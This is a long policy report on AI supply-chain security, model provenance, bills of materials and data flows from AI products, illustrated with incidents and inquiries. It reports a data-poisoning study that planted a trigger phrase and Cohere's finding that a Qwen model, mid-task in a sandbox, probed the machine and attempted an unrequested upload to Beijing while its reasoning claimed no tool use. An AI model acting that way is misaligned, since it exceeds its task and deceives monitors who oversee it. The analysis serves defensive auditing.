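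PyPI recommends a "cooldown", a setting that refuses any version less than, say, three days old. This would have protected users both times, because each malicious release was gone within three hours. The drawback is that a cooldown also delays urgent security fixes, unless the user makes an exception for them.

### Base models, training data and tools

A program that fetches a base model by name can get the wrong one. In 2025 researchers at Palo Alto Networks showed that when a developer deletes an account on Hugging Face, someone else can sometimes register the same name and upload a different model at the old address. Checking the file's hash prevents this.

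Even the right base model can have flaws. The House committees cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). A product built on such a model might inherit the flaw, and a buyer who didn't know the model's origin would have no reason to test for it. Adapting a model may also remove its good properties. The committees report that cheap changes cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest open-weight model from about 95% to between 3% and 6%.

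Training data is harder still to inspect. In 2025 researchers from UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained models of several sizes on data that included poisoned documents. About 250 of these were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase, and the number hardly changed between models with 600 million and 13 billion weights. An evaluator reading samples from a collection of billions of documents is very unlikely to find 250 poisoned ones. Gibberish is a mild form of sabotage, though, and the experiment did not show that more harmful behaviour is as easy to plant.

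Tools connected to an agent are dependencies that have permissions. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) note in *Who Governs the Machine?* that each call to a tool uses the agent's own access rights, so a dishonest tool maker gains access that the user meant to give the agent. In September 2025, researchers found that a tool for sending email through the Postmark service was secretly sending a copy of every message to the tool's author. The previous 15 versions had not done this.

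### Signatures and build provenance

A cryptographic signature links a file to the holder of a secret key. The signer computes the file's hash and signs it with the key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A large model may consist of dozens of files, so the model-signing tool that the Open Source Security Foundation released in 2025 lists the hash of every file and signs the list. Changing, adding or removing a file then makes the signature check fail.

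Build provenance is a signed record of how a file was made, including the source code, build system and instructions used. In March, provenance could have exposed the malicious LiteLLM versions, because they had not come through the normal release process. But LiteLLM adopted PyPI's system for recording provenance only after the attack, so its users had no such record to check.

Signing did not help in October. LiteLLM (2026) states that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version, so a customer who checked the signature would have found it genuine and been falsely reassured. A provenance record might have helped if it had named the repository that supplied the code, since the attacker had switched the repository, but somebody would still have had to notice the change. LiteLLM has since stopped signing with a stored key, which removes the risk of that key being stolen,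 but the October attacker did not need to steal one.

The origin of a model's weights is harder to verify than that of ordinary software. An inspector can often rebuild a program from its source code and compare the result with the published file. Repeating the training of a large model would cost millions of dollars, and small differences in how processors round numbers would usually produce different weights. The inspector therefore has to trust the developer's record of the training or look for evidence in the weights of how they were trained.

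### A bill of materials for one fine-tuned model

An AI bill of materials brings these facts together in one machine-readable list. The two main formats are CycloneDX, which has covered machine learning models since 2023, and SPDX, which added entries for models and datasets in 2024. CISA's minimum elements set out what a software bill of materials should contain, and the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's minimum elements do the same for AI.

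Suppose a contractor sells a ministry a letter-writing assistant, made by fine-tuning an open-weight Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. The main entries might look like this:

| Component | What the bill states | What the ministry can do | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | Name, version, safetensors format, hash | Check that it received the listed file | How the model behaves |
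| Base model | A named Qwen version, with its hash | Look up known problems and test the ancestry | Whether the contractor also mixed in another model |
| Base model's training data | "Unknown" | Note the gap | What the data contained |
| Fine-tuning data | 40,000 of the ministry's old letters, with a hash | Compare them with its archive | Whether the contractor used other data too |
| Inference server | vLLM and its libraries, with versions and hashes | Search lists of known flaws | Flaws that nobody has reported |
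| Connection library | LiteLLM 1.82.6, with its hash | See on March 24 that it doesn't have the malicious versions | Whether the next build will fetch a newer one |
| Search tool | The name of an outside service | Ask what the service receives | What runs on the service's computers |
| Completeness | "Incomplete" | Ask what is missing | Whether the contractor knows |

PyPI warns that a list of names and version numbers without hashes isn't enough to install software securely, because only a hash identifies the exact file. The last row uses a CycloneDX field that lets the list's author mark it as complete, incomplete or of unknown completeness. Marking the list complete would be false for a model with undisclosed training data, even though it would look better to a buyer.

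The base model is the entry in the bill of materials that matters most to governments worried about foreign models. A contractor could omit it or name a different one, and the rest of the bill would look just as convincing.

### What the House committees found

Composer 2, the main model in Cursor, is the best-known recent case of a product built on an undisclosed base model. Anysphere, the American company behind Cursor, built it on a base model from China's Moonshot but sold it as its own. The House committees wrote in their report of November 20, 2026 that this became public only after an independent developer identified the base model. According to press reports in March, the developer had noticed Kimi, the name of Moonshot's models, in an identifier from Cursor's service. With a different identifier, the connection might have stayed secret for longer. Anysphere confirmed it after the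 discovery, and the company's technical report describes it.

The committees began their inquiry in April with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, and added DoorDash in July. All three companies supplied documents and briefed staff. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), which announced the results, lists the models' origins, data and training among the inquiry's subjects.

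| Company | What it told the committees, or what they found |
|---|---|
| Airbnb | Runs customised Qwen models on US-based servers. One assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. |
| DoorDash | Downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. Authorised and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. |
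| Anysphere | Built Composer 2 on a Moonshot model. |

Airbnb's chief executive had said publicly in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen. The Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that the chairmen gave this remark as their main reason for concern. Airbnb's openness thus helped prompt the investigation, which gives other companies a reason not to volunteer a list of their models.

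Use of open-weight models leaves little trace in company accounts. Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports the committees' conclusion that spending is therefore a poor measure of how widely companies use the models. The committees also cite a figure that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading open-model repository over a year. Downloads are a poor measure of use too, because a company can download a model once and use it for millions of conversations, while an automated test may download the same file every night.

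DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, though it could switch models almost immediately for most other uses. It could estimate this because it knew where it was using its models. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that companies can adapt, rename and pass on a model until no later user knows where it came from.

Two Republican chairmen wrote the report, which argues for a policy. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists an AI bill of materials among the report's 12 recommendations. Still, the facts about the three companies come largely from the companies themselves. Three case studies can't show how common hidden base models are.

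### Testing a model's ancestry

Technical tests of ancestry work well if the evaluator has the weights of both models. Training starts from random numbers, so two separately trained models end up with different internal arrangements even if they learn the same things. For example, the 500th unit in a layer of one has no particular relation to the 500th in the other. A fine-tuned copy keeps its parent's arrangement of units.

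Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) turned this into a statistical test in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. They measure how closely the units of two models match in their original order. Then they shuffle the units of one model, which doesn't change what it computes, and measure again. If they do this T times and k of the shuffled versions match at least as well as the original order, then

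p = (1 + k) / (1 + T)

is the probability of so good a match between unrelated models. With 99 shuffles and no equally good match, p is 0.01. Among 210 pairs of open-weight models, the method correctly identified every related pair, including models with a great deal of further training.

A developer could defeat this version by shuffling the units before release. The researchers devised a second test, which matches units that respond alike and then compares them. It still worked on models disguised in this way and could find individual layers that one model had taken from another, but unlike the first test, it does not give an exact probability.

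Composer 2's weights aren't public, so an outsider could not have used either test and would have had to compare answers instead. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that gives models many short prompts and checks how often the suspected child and parent continue them in the same way, compared with unrelated models. On more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the relationships that the test reported were real, and it found 80% to 90% of those that existed. The same accuracy may not hold for Composer 2, because the largest of these models had 4 billion weights while Moonshot's have around a trillion, and because Cursor adds its own instructions and tools, which also affect the answers.

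Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers, copies none of the original's weights, so tests that compare weights may find no relation between the two models. US agencies accuse leading Chinese developers of distilling American models. To record distillation, a bill of materials would have to treat the answers as training data, and the developer would have to admit to using them.

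### Whether a list of components is worth having

Critics say that a bill of materials doesn't prove that it is complete or that the components it lists are safe. The LiteLLM attacks support both objections. Ordinary bills list only what is inside the finished product, so they would have omitted both Trivy, a tool that LiteLLM used while building its library, and the agent platform behind the October attack. On October 21, a bill that listed "LiteLLM 1.107.0" with the right hash and a valid signature would have been entirely accurate, even though that release was unsafe.

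Defenders usually make the more modest claim that a list helps people find out quickly whether a new problem affects them. In May 2026 attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 packages for JavaScript programmers and two for Python, including the official library of the French developer Mistral. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) on that attack ruled out any effect on its product, because LiteLLM calls Mistral's service directly and doesn't include the library. After LiteLLM itself was attacked in March, it gave customers scripts to search their build records for the malicious versions. A customer with an up-to-date, nested list of everything it ran could have searched that instead, and would have found LiteLLM even where another program had installed it, as happened on McMahon's computer.

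Incomplete lists are a more serious difficulty. The first official US minimum elements for these lists, from 2021, call for a distinction between components that have no further dependencies and components whose dependencies the list's author doesn't know. This helps when the supplier is honest. To catch dishonest omissions, an evaluator can scan an installed product and compare its files with the list, but needs special access to scan a service that runs on the developer's servers.

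*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) proposes a way to score such evidence automatically. It rates protections such as version pinning, signing and scanning from 0 to 3, then uses fixed rules to calculate how feasible each known type of attack is. The researchers tried this on five open-source AI projects, then raised the scores of selected protections to the maximum and recalculated. The overall risk index fell from 198 to 184 for KServe, a program for running models, and from 324 to 266 for another project. The worst single risk didn't change, because the attacks behind it depended on protections whose scores they hadn't raised. The improvement also follows partly from the rules, under which a stronger protection can never increase the risk, and it doesn't measure whether fewer attacks would succeed.

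A bill of materials gives a buyer a statement to hold the supplier to, which even good tests can't provide. If a government customer had demanded a signed one for Composer 2, Anysphere would have had to disclose the Chinese model, admit that the list was incomplete, or sign a false document.

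## Data flows and telemetry: what leaves the user's systems

A bill of materials lists the model and libraries in a ministry's assistant, but it doesn't show who receives the letters that staff paste into it. To find out, someone has to trace the data from the user's keyboard to every company that handles it.

### The path of one request

Suppose an official pastes a 10,000-word draft contract into a contractor's AI assistant, which uses a hosted model, and asks for a shorter version of one clause. The request includes the question, the whole contract, the contractor's own instructions and perhaps related documents from the ministry's files. The model doesn't retain earlier requests, so the software usually resends the whole conversation with each question, and after ten questions it has sent the contract ten times. Some services store the conversation on their own servers instead, which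 reduces the traffic but leaves a longer-lived copy.

Encryption protects the request in transit. The ministry's internet provider can see where the request is going and roughly how big it is, but cannot read it. This protection ends at the first server that can decrypt the request, which in this example is the contractor's. That server decrypts the request, adds the instructions, encrypts the result and sends it to the model's host, which may rent its machines from a cloud company. The contractor and the host can each keep a copy.

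At the host, software checks the request for signs of misuse and runs the model. Many hosts keep the partly processed text for a few minutes so that a follow-up question takes less computing to answer. The reply returns by the same route. If the model searches the web, some of the official's text may also go to a search company and the sites in its results.

Searches can send out more data than the user expects. *Claude Code* (Lazzaroni, 2026) describes complaints that Anthropic's coding assistant put users' personal email addresses into requests to outside websites. One user blamed this for dozens of fraudulent emails a day, though the link is hard to prove. The first reports dated from April 2026. Anthropic apologised and added a protection, but tests published on November 9 raised doubts about whether it worked.

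How long the copies are kept depends on the customer's contract as well as the model. By default, Anthropic keeps data from consumers who allow training about 60 times as long as data from commercial customers. The longer data is stored, the more of it a theft or an administrator's mistake can expose. IAPP's *DeepSeek and the China data question* describes a database that DeepSeek had left open to the public, with over a million lines of chat histories and secret keys.

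### Who can demand the copies

Courts and governments can demand whatever a company has stored, and can sometimes make it store more. In May 2025, a US judge hearing a copyright case brought by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT and API output that it would otherwise have deleted. The obligation lasted until late September and did not affect API customers with a zero-retention agreement, because OpenAI did not store their output.

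Storing data in Europe does not necessarily put it beyond the reach of American law. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities with a valid order can obtain data that an American provider controls, even if it is stored abroad. In June 2025, a Microsoft executive testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to US authorities without France's consent. He added that this had never happened.

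China's National Intelligence Law requires companies to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Fedasiuk argues that users who share contracts and code with services hosted in China are in effect putting them in a database open to the Chinese government. He cites the legal power but no case in which officials used it to obtain AI prompts. China's foreign ministry has denied that the government asks companies to collect or store data illegally. That denial does not rule out demands under the intelligence law, which would be legal in China.

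### Telemetry from the same session

While the official edits the contract, the assistant may also send telemetry to its developer and to an outside error-tracking company, as Claude Code does.

The operating system may also send reports, which an evaluator who examined only the assistant would miss. *Coding agent and developer tool records in Windows 11 diagnostic data* (2026) describes a researcher's finding that a Windows 11 component checks running programs for file names including claude.exe and cursor.exe, and queues a record for upload. Users can turn this off in the settings. The researcher tested the check for coding agents on only one virtual machine and did not verify whether it is active on other computers.

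Another stream of data comes from the web pages where customers manage their accounts. OpenAI used an outside supplier, Mixpanel, to analyse how people used its API site. In November 2025 an attacker copied some of Mixpanel's data. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), Mixpanel became aware of the attack on November 9 and gave OpenAI the affected dataset on November 25. The dataset contained names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account identifiers. OpenAI ruled out exposure of conversations, API requests, passwords or keys, and stopped using Mixpanel.

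OpenAI at first described those affected as API users. In December it added that they included some ChatGPT users who had contacted its help centre or logged in to the API site. Even this "limited" data could cause problems for a government, because a list of the people who manage a ministry's AI accounts would help anyone trying to send them fraudulent emails.

A ministry that runs open-weight models itself may have other usage reports to switch off besides vLLM's, because other tools for building AI applications send their own and have separate settings. An administrator who switches off one tool's reports may reasonably believe that the whole system has stopped sending them, even if other tools still do.

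### Uploads that the settings did not stop

On September 18, 2026, a technology blogger called ferstar published an analysis of ZCode, Zhipu's coding assistant. 虎嗅网's *AI编程Agent ZCode被曝自动上传用户项目全历史数据，引发行业隐私安全质疑* (2026) reports that he found an encrypted archive of about 313 megabytes while investigating unusual disk use. It covered about 42,000 files, over 80% of them from the project's change history. A change history can be more sensitive than the current code because it may still contain passwords that a programmer has deleted.

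ZCode packed logged-in users' projects into encrypted archives, to which only Zhipu had the key, and tried to send them to Alibaba's cloud. Neither of the two switches in the program that appeared to prevent this did so.

Accounts differ on how much data reached Zhipu. Goodtech's *ZCode pris la main dans le sac* (2026) reports 564 upload attempts and describes the data as siphoned off. Antipov's *ИИ для программистов тайно отправлял их проекты в облако* (2026) reports that the blogger's large archive exceeded the server's size limit, but that the server accepted a small test project. The blogger's archive may therefore never have reached Zhipu, though other users' smaller projects could have.

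Zhipu apologised, blamed a feature that was on by default, and said it destroyed the data after use. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Z.ai Disables ZCode Features Over Privacy Concerns* that the company disabled features of the program. Zhipu also published the source code, so outsiders can now check what the program sends, but they cannot tell from code that runs on users' machines what happened to archives already on the server.

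American products have drawn similar complaints. 虎嗅网 describes a test in which an independent researcher, cereblab, recorded the network traffic of Grok Build, xAI's coding assistant. The assistant uploaded the whole project to Google's cloud, including passwords and files that the user had told it not to read. Turning off the setting for improving the model did not stop the uploads.

In July 2026, China's National Vulnerability Database, which is affiliated with the industry ministry, said that versions of Claude Code could send users' locations and identifiers to Anthropic without consent, according to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026). It advised users to remove the program or install a version without the code that could do this. Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude Code from July 10.

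The Chinese notice described something closer to undisclosed telemetry than to a "backdoor", which usually means a hidden way into a system. An Anthropic engineer later confirmed that the transmissions were a deliberate experiment, according to 虎嗅网. Anthropic blocks users in China, so it has an obvious reason to know where its users are. That might justify the purpose of the collection, but not the failure to tell users about it.

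### South Korea's inquiry into DeepSeek

Private individuals found the problems in ZCode and Grok Build. A regulator can go further because it can require a company to explain itself. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission did this in 2025, after DeepSeek launched its app there in January. The commission had already spent about five months inspecting six major AI services, including those of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, according to Asia Business Daily (2025).

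DeepSeek suspended new downloads in February and gave the commission documents on its transfers abroad. The commission announced its findings on April 24. Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) reports that user data went to four companies in China and the United States. The full text of users' prompts went to one of them, Beijing Volcano Engine, a cloud provider affiliated with TikTok's owner ByteDance.

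Nam Seok, who led the investigation, said that ChatGPT and other services also send data abroad, but that DeepSeek had done so without informing its users or obtaining their permission. DeepSeek argued that it needed the transfers to improve security and the app's design. The commission replied that this didn't require sending whole prompts. It was therefore examining whether the purpose justified the content sent, which an inspector cannot judge from a list of recipients alone.

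DeepSeek stopped sending prompts to Volcano Engine during the inquiry, probably on April 10. The Reuters story in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea data protection authority finds DeepSeek breached data privacy rules* attributes that date to the commission's statement, and Korea JoongAng Daily also gives it. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data* gives March 10.

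The commission also found that users could not opt out of having DeepSeek train on their prompts. The company added an opt-out on March 17. Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) notes that DeepSeek claimed not to collect data from children under 14 but had no way of checking ages at registration. The company introduced an age check during the inquiry.

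The commission issued a "corrective recommendation" that DeepSeek delete the transferred prompts, establish a legal basis for sending data abroad and publish a privacy policy in Korean. If DeepSeek accepted within ten days, the recommendation would count as a formal order, and the company would have to report its progress within 60 days. The commission planned at least two follow-up checks. On April 28 DeepSeek accepted the recommendations in part and resumed downloads, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*.

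### Taiwan's fixed indicators

Taiwan's National Security Bureau scored five Chinese AI apps against a published list. It inspected the apps with two criminal investigation agencies and announced the results in November 2025. The Taipei Times (2025) reports that the inspectors used version 4.0 of the digital ministry's security testing standard for mobile apps. They checked 15 indicators in five categories: collection of personal data, excessive permissions, transmission and sharing of data, extraction of system information, and access to biometric data.

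| App | Developer | Indicators violated, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Tongyi | Alibaba | 11 |
| Doubao | ByteDance | 10 |
| Yuanbao | Tencent | 10 |
| Yiyan | Baidu | 9 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 8 |

Common violations included asking for the user's location, collecting screenshots and forcing users to accept unreasonable privacy terms. The inspectors separately tested the apps' output, using ten indicators from Taiwan's AI evaluation centre, and found pro-Beijing bias and disinformation.

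A fixed list lets inspectors compare products and repeat the test after an update. The bureau had already applied 15 indicators in the same number of categories to five other Chinese apps, including WeChat and the Chinese version of TikTok, as the Taipei Times (2025) reported that July. But a count gives a harsh privacy notice as much weight as the collection of biometric data. The bureau's announcement also included no scores for American or Taiwanese apps, and many ordinary apps ask for location, so it is hard to tell how unusual a score of eight is.

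The scores had little visible effect on which apps officials could use. Taiwan had banned DeepSeek, which had the fewest violations, from government devices in February, nine months before the results came out. Three days after the bureau's results appeared in the press, the deputy digital minister said that all government agencies were barred from using AI apps developed in China (Taipei Times, 2025). That rule depends on an app's origin, so a better score would not exempt an app.

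### What the House committee measured and inferred

In April 2025, the US House of Representatives' select committee on the Chinese Communist Party issued a report that called DeepSeek's app a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering. The committee drew on technical work by others. NowSecure (2025), which sells app testing, had run DeepSeek's iPhone app on real devices and examined its traffic. Feroot, another security company, had studied the website's login page. Tau (2025), in *Researchers link DeepSeek’s chatbot to Chinese Mobile*, reports that the Associated Press asked two academics to check Feroot's findings.

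| The committee's claim | What the evidence showed | What the committee inferred |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China | DeepSeek's privacy policy said that it stored data there | Nothing, since DeepSeek admitted it |
| Much of the data travels without meaningful protection | The iPhone app sent some registration and device data unencrypted | That the problem was broader; the chat addresses on NowSecure's list use encrypted connections |
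| Data passes through China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company | The login page contained code linked to China Mobile's systems | That data really went there; no researcher saw any do so in tests from North America |
| DeepSeek collects the way a person types | The privacy policy listed typing patterns | That the app did so in practice; DeepSeek told the South Korean commission that it never had |
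| The app is a channel for intelligence gathering | Chinese law obliges companies to cooperate | That the authorities use this power on DeepSeek's data |

The committee claimed more about China Mobile than its evidence supported. It acknowledged that the extent of any transmission was unconfirmed, but also wrote that DeepSeek "ensures" that Americans' data travels through networks under Chinese government control. One of the academics, Joel Reardon, thought the code was probably active for some users or some ways of logging in. His view justifies more tests, perhaps with a Chinese telephone number, but it doesn't establish where Americans' data went.

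The committee's claim about ByteDance was better supported. NowSecure saw DeepSeek's app send device data to Volcengine, ByteDance's cloud platform (the South Korean commission's "Volcano Engine"). The address it tested was in the United States and registered to an American telecommunications company, so checking only the country and registered owner would not have revealed a Chinese connection. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), NowSecure could not tell whether DeepSeek was only renting computing services or also sharing data with ByteDance. Later that month, the South Korean commission, which had DeepSeek's documents, established that whole prompts had gone to the platform.

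### Relay services

A relay service sits between users and several AI developers and offers all their models through one interface. Relays are popular in China because Anthropic and OpenAI do not support users there. In June 2026 China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency, warned developers about them. The ministry said some relays lacked proper qualifications and kept user data on their servers without adequate encryption, so others could steal or sell it (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*). It also warned of unauthorised cross-border data transfers.

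The ministry has an interest in keeping Chinese code away from American companies, but its technical point is sound. A relay has to decrypt each request before passing it on, so its operator can read every request and response. The developer's promises about retention don't bind that operator. The developer also may not know who the real user is, because the requests come from the relay's account.

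Some relays are legitimate, and a contractor may use one to save money or switch easily between models. For a ministry, the relay is one more company with a readable copy of the contract. An organisation can get much the same convenience by running a program such as LiteLLM on its own machines, but it then takes on the dependency risks that LiteLLM's users encountered twice in 2026.

### Records that catch misuse

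Developers have good reasons to keep records. Faults are hard to repair without knowing their cause, and some misuse is visible only across many requests. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations. The attackers had divided the work into small tasks that looked innocent individually. A filter that checked each request separately and kept no record would probably have missed the pattern.

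A defence ministry or a law firm sees the same records as a risk because a thief, a court or a foreign government could obtain them. Several compromises exist, but each requires the developer or the customer to give up something they want.

Under zero retention, the host deletes the request and reply once it has answered. Automatic checks can still run while the text is in memory. The host can no longer compare new requests with earlier ones, and the customer loses evidence that might help after an incident. Features that depend on storage, such as uploaded files, may not work or may fall outside the agreement. Some zero-retention agreements still let the host keep requests that its filters have flagged.

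Customers can instead keep the full logs themselves. Amazon's Bedrock service can write requests and replies to storage in the customer's own account. The ministry can then investigate its own staff and show the developer the relevant logs if something goes wrong. But the developer can no longer search for attacks that spread across many customers, and a dishonest customer will not hand over its logs. Thieves with stolen credentials, like those who attacked LiteLLM's users in October, also have good reason to prefer accounts where logging is off.

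The developer could also keep only summary statistics. Anthropic described one such system, Clio, in 2024. A model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and staff see descriptions of groups above a minimum size. This can reveal a new kind of fraud involving hundreds of accounts. But the raw text still passes through the developer's servers, and a lone attacker with an unusual method may be in a group too small to appear.

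Differential privacy, a mathematical standard for publishing statistics, makes this trade-off exact. Let D and D′ be two sets of records that differ by one person, and let M be the procedure that produces the statistic. M meets the standard if, for every set of results S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A small ε means that one person's records barely change the probability of any result. For example, a developer can add random noise with an average size of 1/ε to a count of users before publishing it. With ε = 0.1, the count will typically be wrong by about 10, and one person's records can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%. An error of 10 hardly matters in a count of 50,000 users who suffered a crash, but the count cannot reveal a single user building malware, because the method is designed to hide whether any one person is in the data.

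For a ministry, customer-held logs look like the best of these compromises. The developer knows who the customer is, and the ministry has its own reasons to look for misuse by its staff. The arrangement would work much worse for a free app with millions of anonymous users. A ministry could also run the weights on its own hardware, which would keep the content on its own systems, but then nobody outside the ministry could notice an intruder using the model.

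### The questions a criterion has to answer

A criterion for data flows would have to ask the same six questions about every stream: its content, recipient, place, purpose, retention and legal exposure. A contractor that sold a ministry a letter-writing assistant might answer like this:

| Stream | Content | Recipient | Place | Purpose | Retention | Legal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests and replies | Letters, attachments, earlier conversation | Contractor and cloud host | Germany | Writing the reply | Until the reply is complete | German and EU law; US law through the host's parent company |
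| Flagged requests | Full text | Host's safety staff | Germany and the US | Detecting misuse | Two years | The same |
| Crash reports | Error and software version, no letters | Error-tracking company | US | Repairing faults | 90 days | US law |
| Account analytics | Names, email addresses, pages viewed | Analytics company | US | Improving the account pages | One year | US law |

A contractor that described only the first stream could truthfully advertise zero retention and German hosting. The ministry would not know that American staff can read flagged letters for two years, or that the analytics company holds the kind of data that Mixpanel lost.

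"Place" also needs a precise definition. Fedasiuk proposes that US regulators make AI providers disclose where user data is "processed, stored, and accessible". "Accessible" matters most, because an engineer in another country may be able to open a file stored on a German server. He concedes that many users who care mainly about price will ignore these disclosures, but a procurement office can make them a condition of the contract.

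Evaluators need to record the purpose of each data flow and judge whether that purpose requires the data sent. The contractor's analytics company may not need names to count page views, just as Volcano Engine did not need whole prompts to improve an app's design. Legal exposure can change even when the product does not. If an American company bought the German contractor, the letters would still travel by the same route to the same servers, but the ministry would have to fill in the last column again.

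## Why data flows are hard to audit

A contractor could list its data flows in a table in an afternoon, but checking the table would take far longer. An inspector has to find out whether any unlisted data leaves the ministry's systems, and no single method covers the data's whole route.

### From reading code to planting false data

Inspectors usually start with the code, which shows where a program can send data, under what conditions, and which settings are supposed to prevent it. It also contains branches that a short test would miss because they rarely run. But code shows only what could happen. DeepSeek's login page, for example, contained China Mobile code, but no researcher saw it send any data. The inspector must also confirm that the installed program matches the code, ideally by rebuilding it and comparing the files. Many programs fetch new settings from the maker's server at start-up,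 which can turn on a data flow that was inactive when the inspector read the code. Model weights are even harder to inspect because they contain no line that names a file and a destination, and nobody can yet interpret billions of numbers well enough to rule out a particular behaviour.

An inspector can check what a program actually does by placing a recorder between the test machine and the internet. The recorder logs the destination address, time and size of every transmission, even when the contents are encrypted. This is often enough to expose a false statement about what the program sends. If an official asks a one-line question and the assistant sends 300 megabytes, it has sent more than the question. But a stolen password takes up only a few dozen bytes, too few to stand out in an ordinary request. The address identifies at best the first server that receives the data, and sometimes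 doesn't reveal who really operates that server, as NowSecure found with DeepSeek's app.

To read an app's traffic, the inspector has to decrypt it in a test environment. Before an app sends anything, it normally checks the server's certificate, a signed file that proves the server owns its name. On a test machine, the inspector can add their own certificate authority, so the machine trusts any certificate they issue. A program called a proxy then stands in for the real server. The app encrypts its request for the proxy, which decrypts it, saves a readable copy, encrypts it again and sends it to the real server.

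Some apps accept only one particular certificate, which blocks inspectors as well as attackers. The inspector can remove that check, but is then testing an altered app. An extra layer of encryption inside the app, like the one on ZCode's archives, also prevents the proxy from reading the data. An inspector who controls the machine can still record the data just before the app encrypts it, but this takes much more work.

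Inspectors can also run the system with no outside connection and log the connections it attempts. The log shows the destinations without any data leaving the system, and any feature that still works evidently doesn't need a server. However, software often stops after its first failed connection, so the inspector doesn't see which connections would have followed. Imitation servers can keep it running if the inspector can guess which replies it needs. Software can also detect that it is offline and send nothing.

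Marked data is the only one of these methods that can reveal what happens beyond the first server. The inspector plants items that exist nowhere else, such as an invented email address in a letter, or a fake cloud password that triggers an alarm when someone uses it. If mail arrives at the invented address, somebody has obtained the letter. Using a different marker for each route shows which route leaked. The absence of mail or alarms is only weak evidence that nobody kept the data, because a company could store the letter for five years without opening it.

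Software can also track marked data inside a single machine. In 2010 researchers from Penn State, Duke University and Intel built TaintDroid, a modified version of Android that labelled sensitive data and followed the labels from one part of an app to another. They found that 15 of 30 popular apps sent users' locations to advertising servers. This kind of tracking works well when programs copy data largely intact. But a language model mixes its whole input into each word of its output, so if any of the input were labelled, the entire reply would be too, whether or not it contained anything secret.

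### Servers, places and destinations nobody wrote

After a request reaches a server, the server's operator can send a copy to another company without leaving any trace on the user's network. South Korea's privacy commission could trace DeepSeek's transfers because it had the company's documents, but an outside researcher without legal powers would probably have had to guess.

Software can also behave differently for an inspector. From 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and fully controlled pollution only while a test was running. An AI company wouldn't even need to detect the test. It could turn on extra data collection only in one country, or for one user in a hundred, and a laboratory outside that group would not record it. Inspectors can vary the conditions, but covering every combination of five countries, four types of account, three operating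 systems and ten versions a year would mean testing 600 set-ups a year.

Agents pose an auditing problem that ordinary apps don't, because they may contact an address that appears nowhere in their code. In an ordinary app, a programmer wrote each destination or the rule that produces it. In prompt injection, an attacker supplies the agent with the address, but a case that came to light in October 2026 had no known attacker.

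### The upload attempt by Alibaba's Qwen model

On October 26, 2026, Cohere announced in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send a file to cloud storage in Beijing. Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells its own models to companies and governments, had been testing the model as an agent in a sandbox, a closed environment with no route to the internet. Alibaba had released the model as open weights on August 24, and by late October it had more than three million downloads from Hugging Face (Cornelißen, 2026, *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*).

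Cohere was testing an open source Qwen3.8 model on CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark that gives agents the work of a security analyst. One task was to write a rule for detecting malware that someone downloads with curl, a common file transfer program, and then runs. Partway through, the model instead issued commands that listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer programs the machine had and read its network settings. It then issued a curl command to upload a short test string to a storage bucket on Alibaba's cloud, but the sandbox blocked the upload. Franzen (2026), in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'*, points out that the upload did not include the list of files or the network settings.

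Just before this, the model had written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed the attempt, and Cohere noticed the attempt only because it logged the blocked commands. According to Cornelißen, the reasoning also referred to an earlier conversation that never took place, which suggests confusion more than concealment.

Cohere saw such behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000. When Cohere reran the task, the model wrote a correct rule. This is weak evidence, because behaviour this rare would almost never appear twice in a row, whatever its cause.

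Cohere then tried to provoke the behaviour by giving the model the start of its own earlier output, including an unfinished command, and having it complete the text hundreds of times. Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, reports that 23% to 36% of the completions contained an internal address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. When Cohere added the curl option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions with a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share with a host on Cohere's watchlist from 0.5% to 23%.

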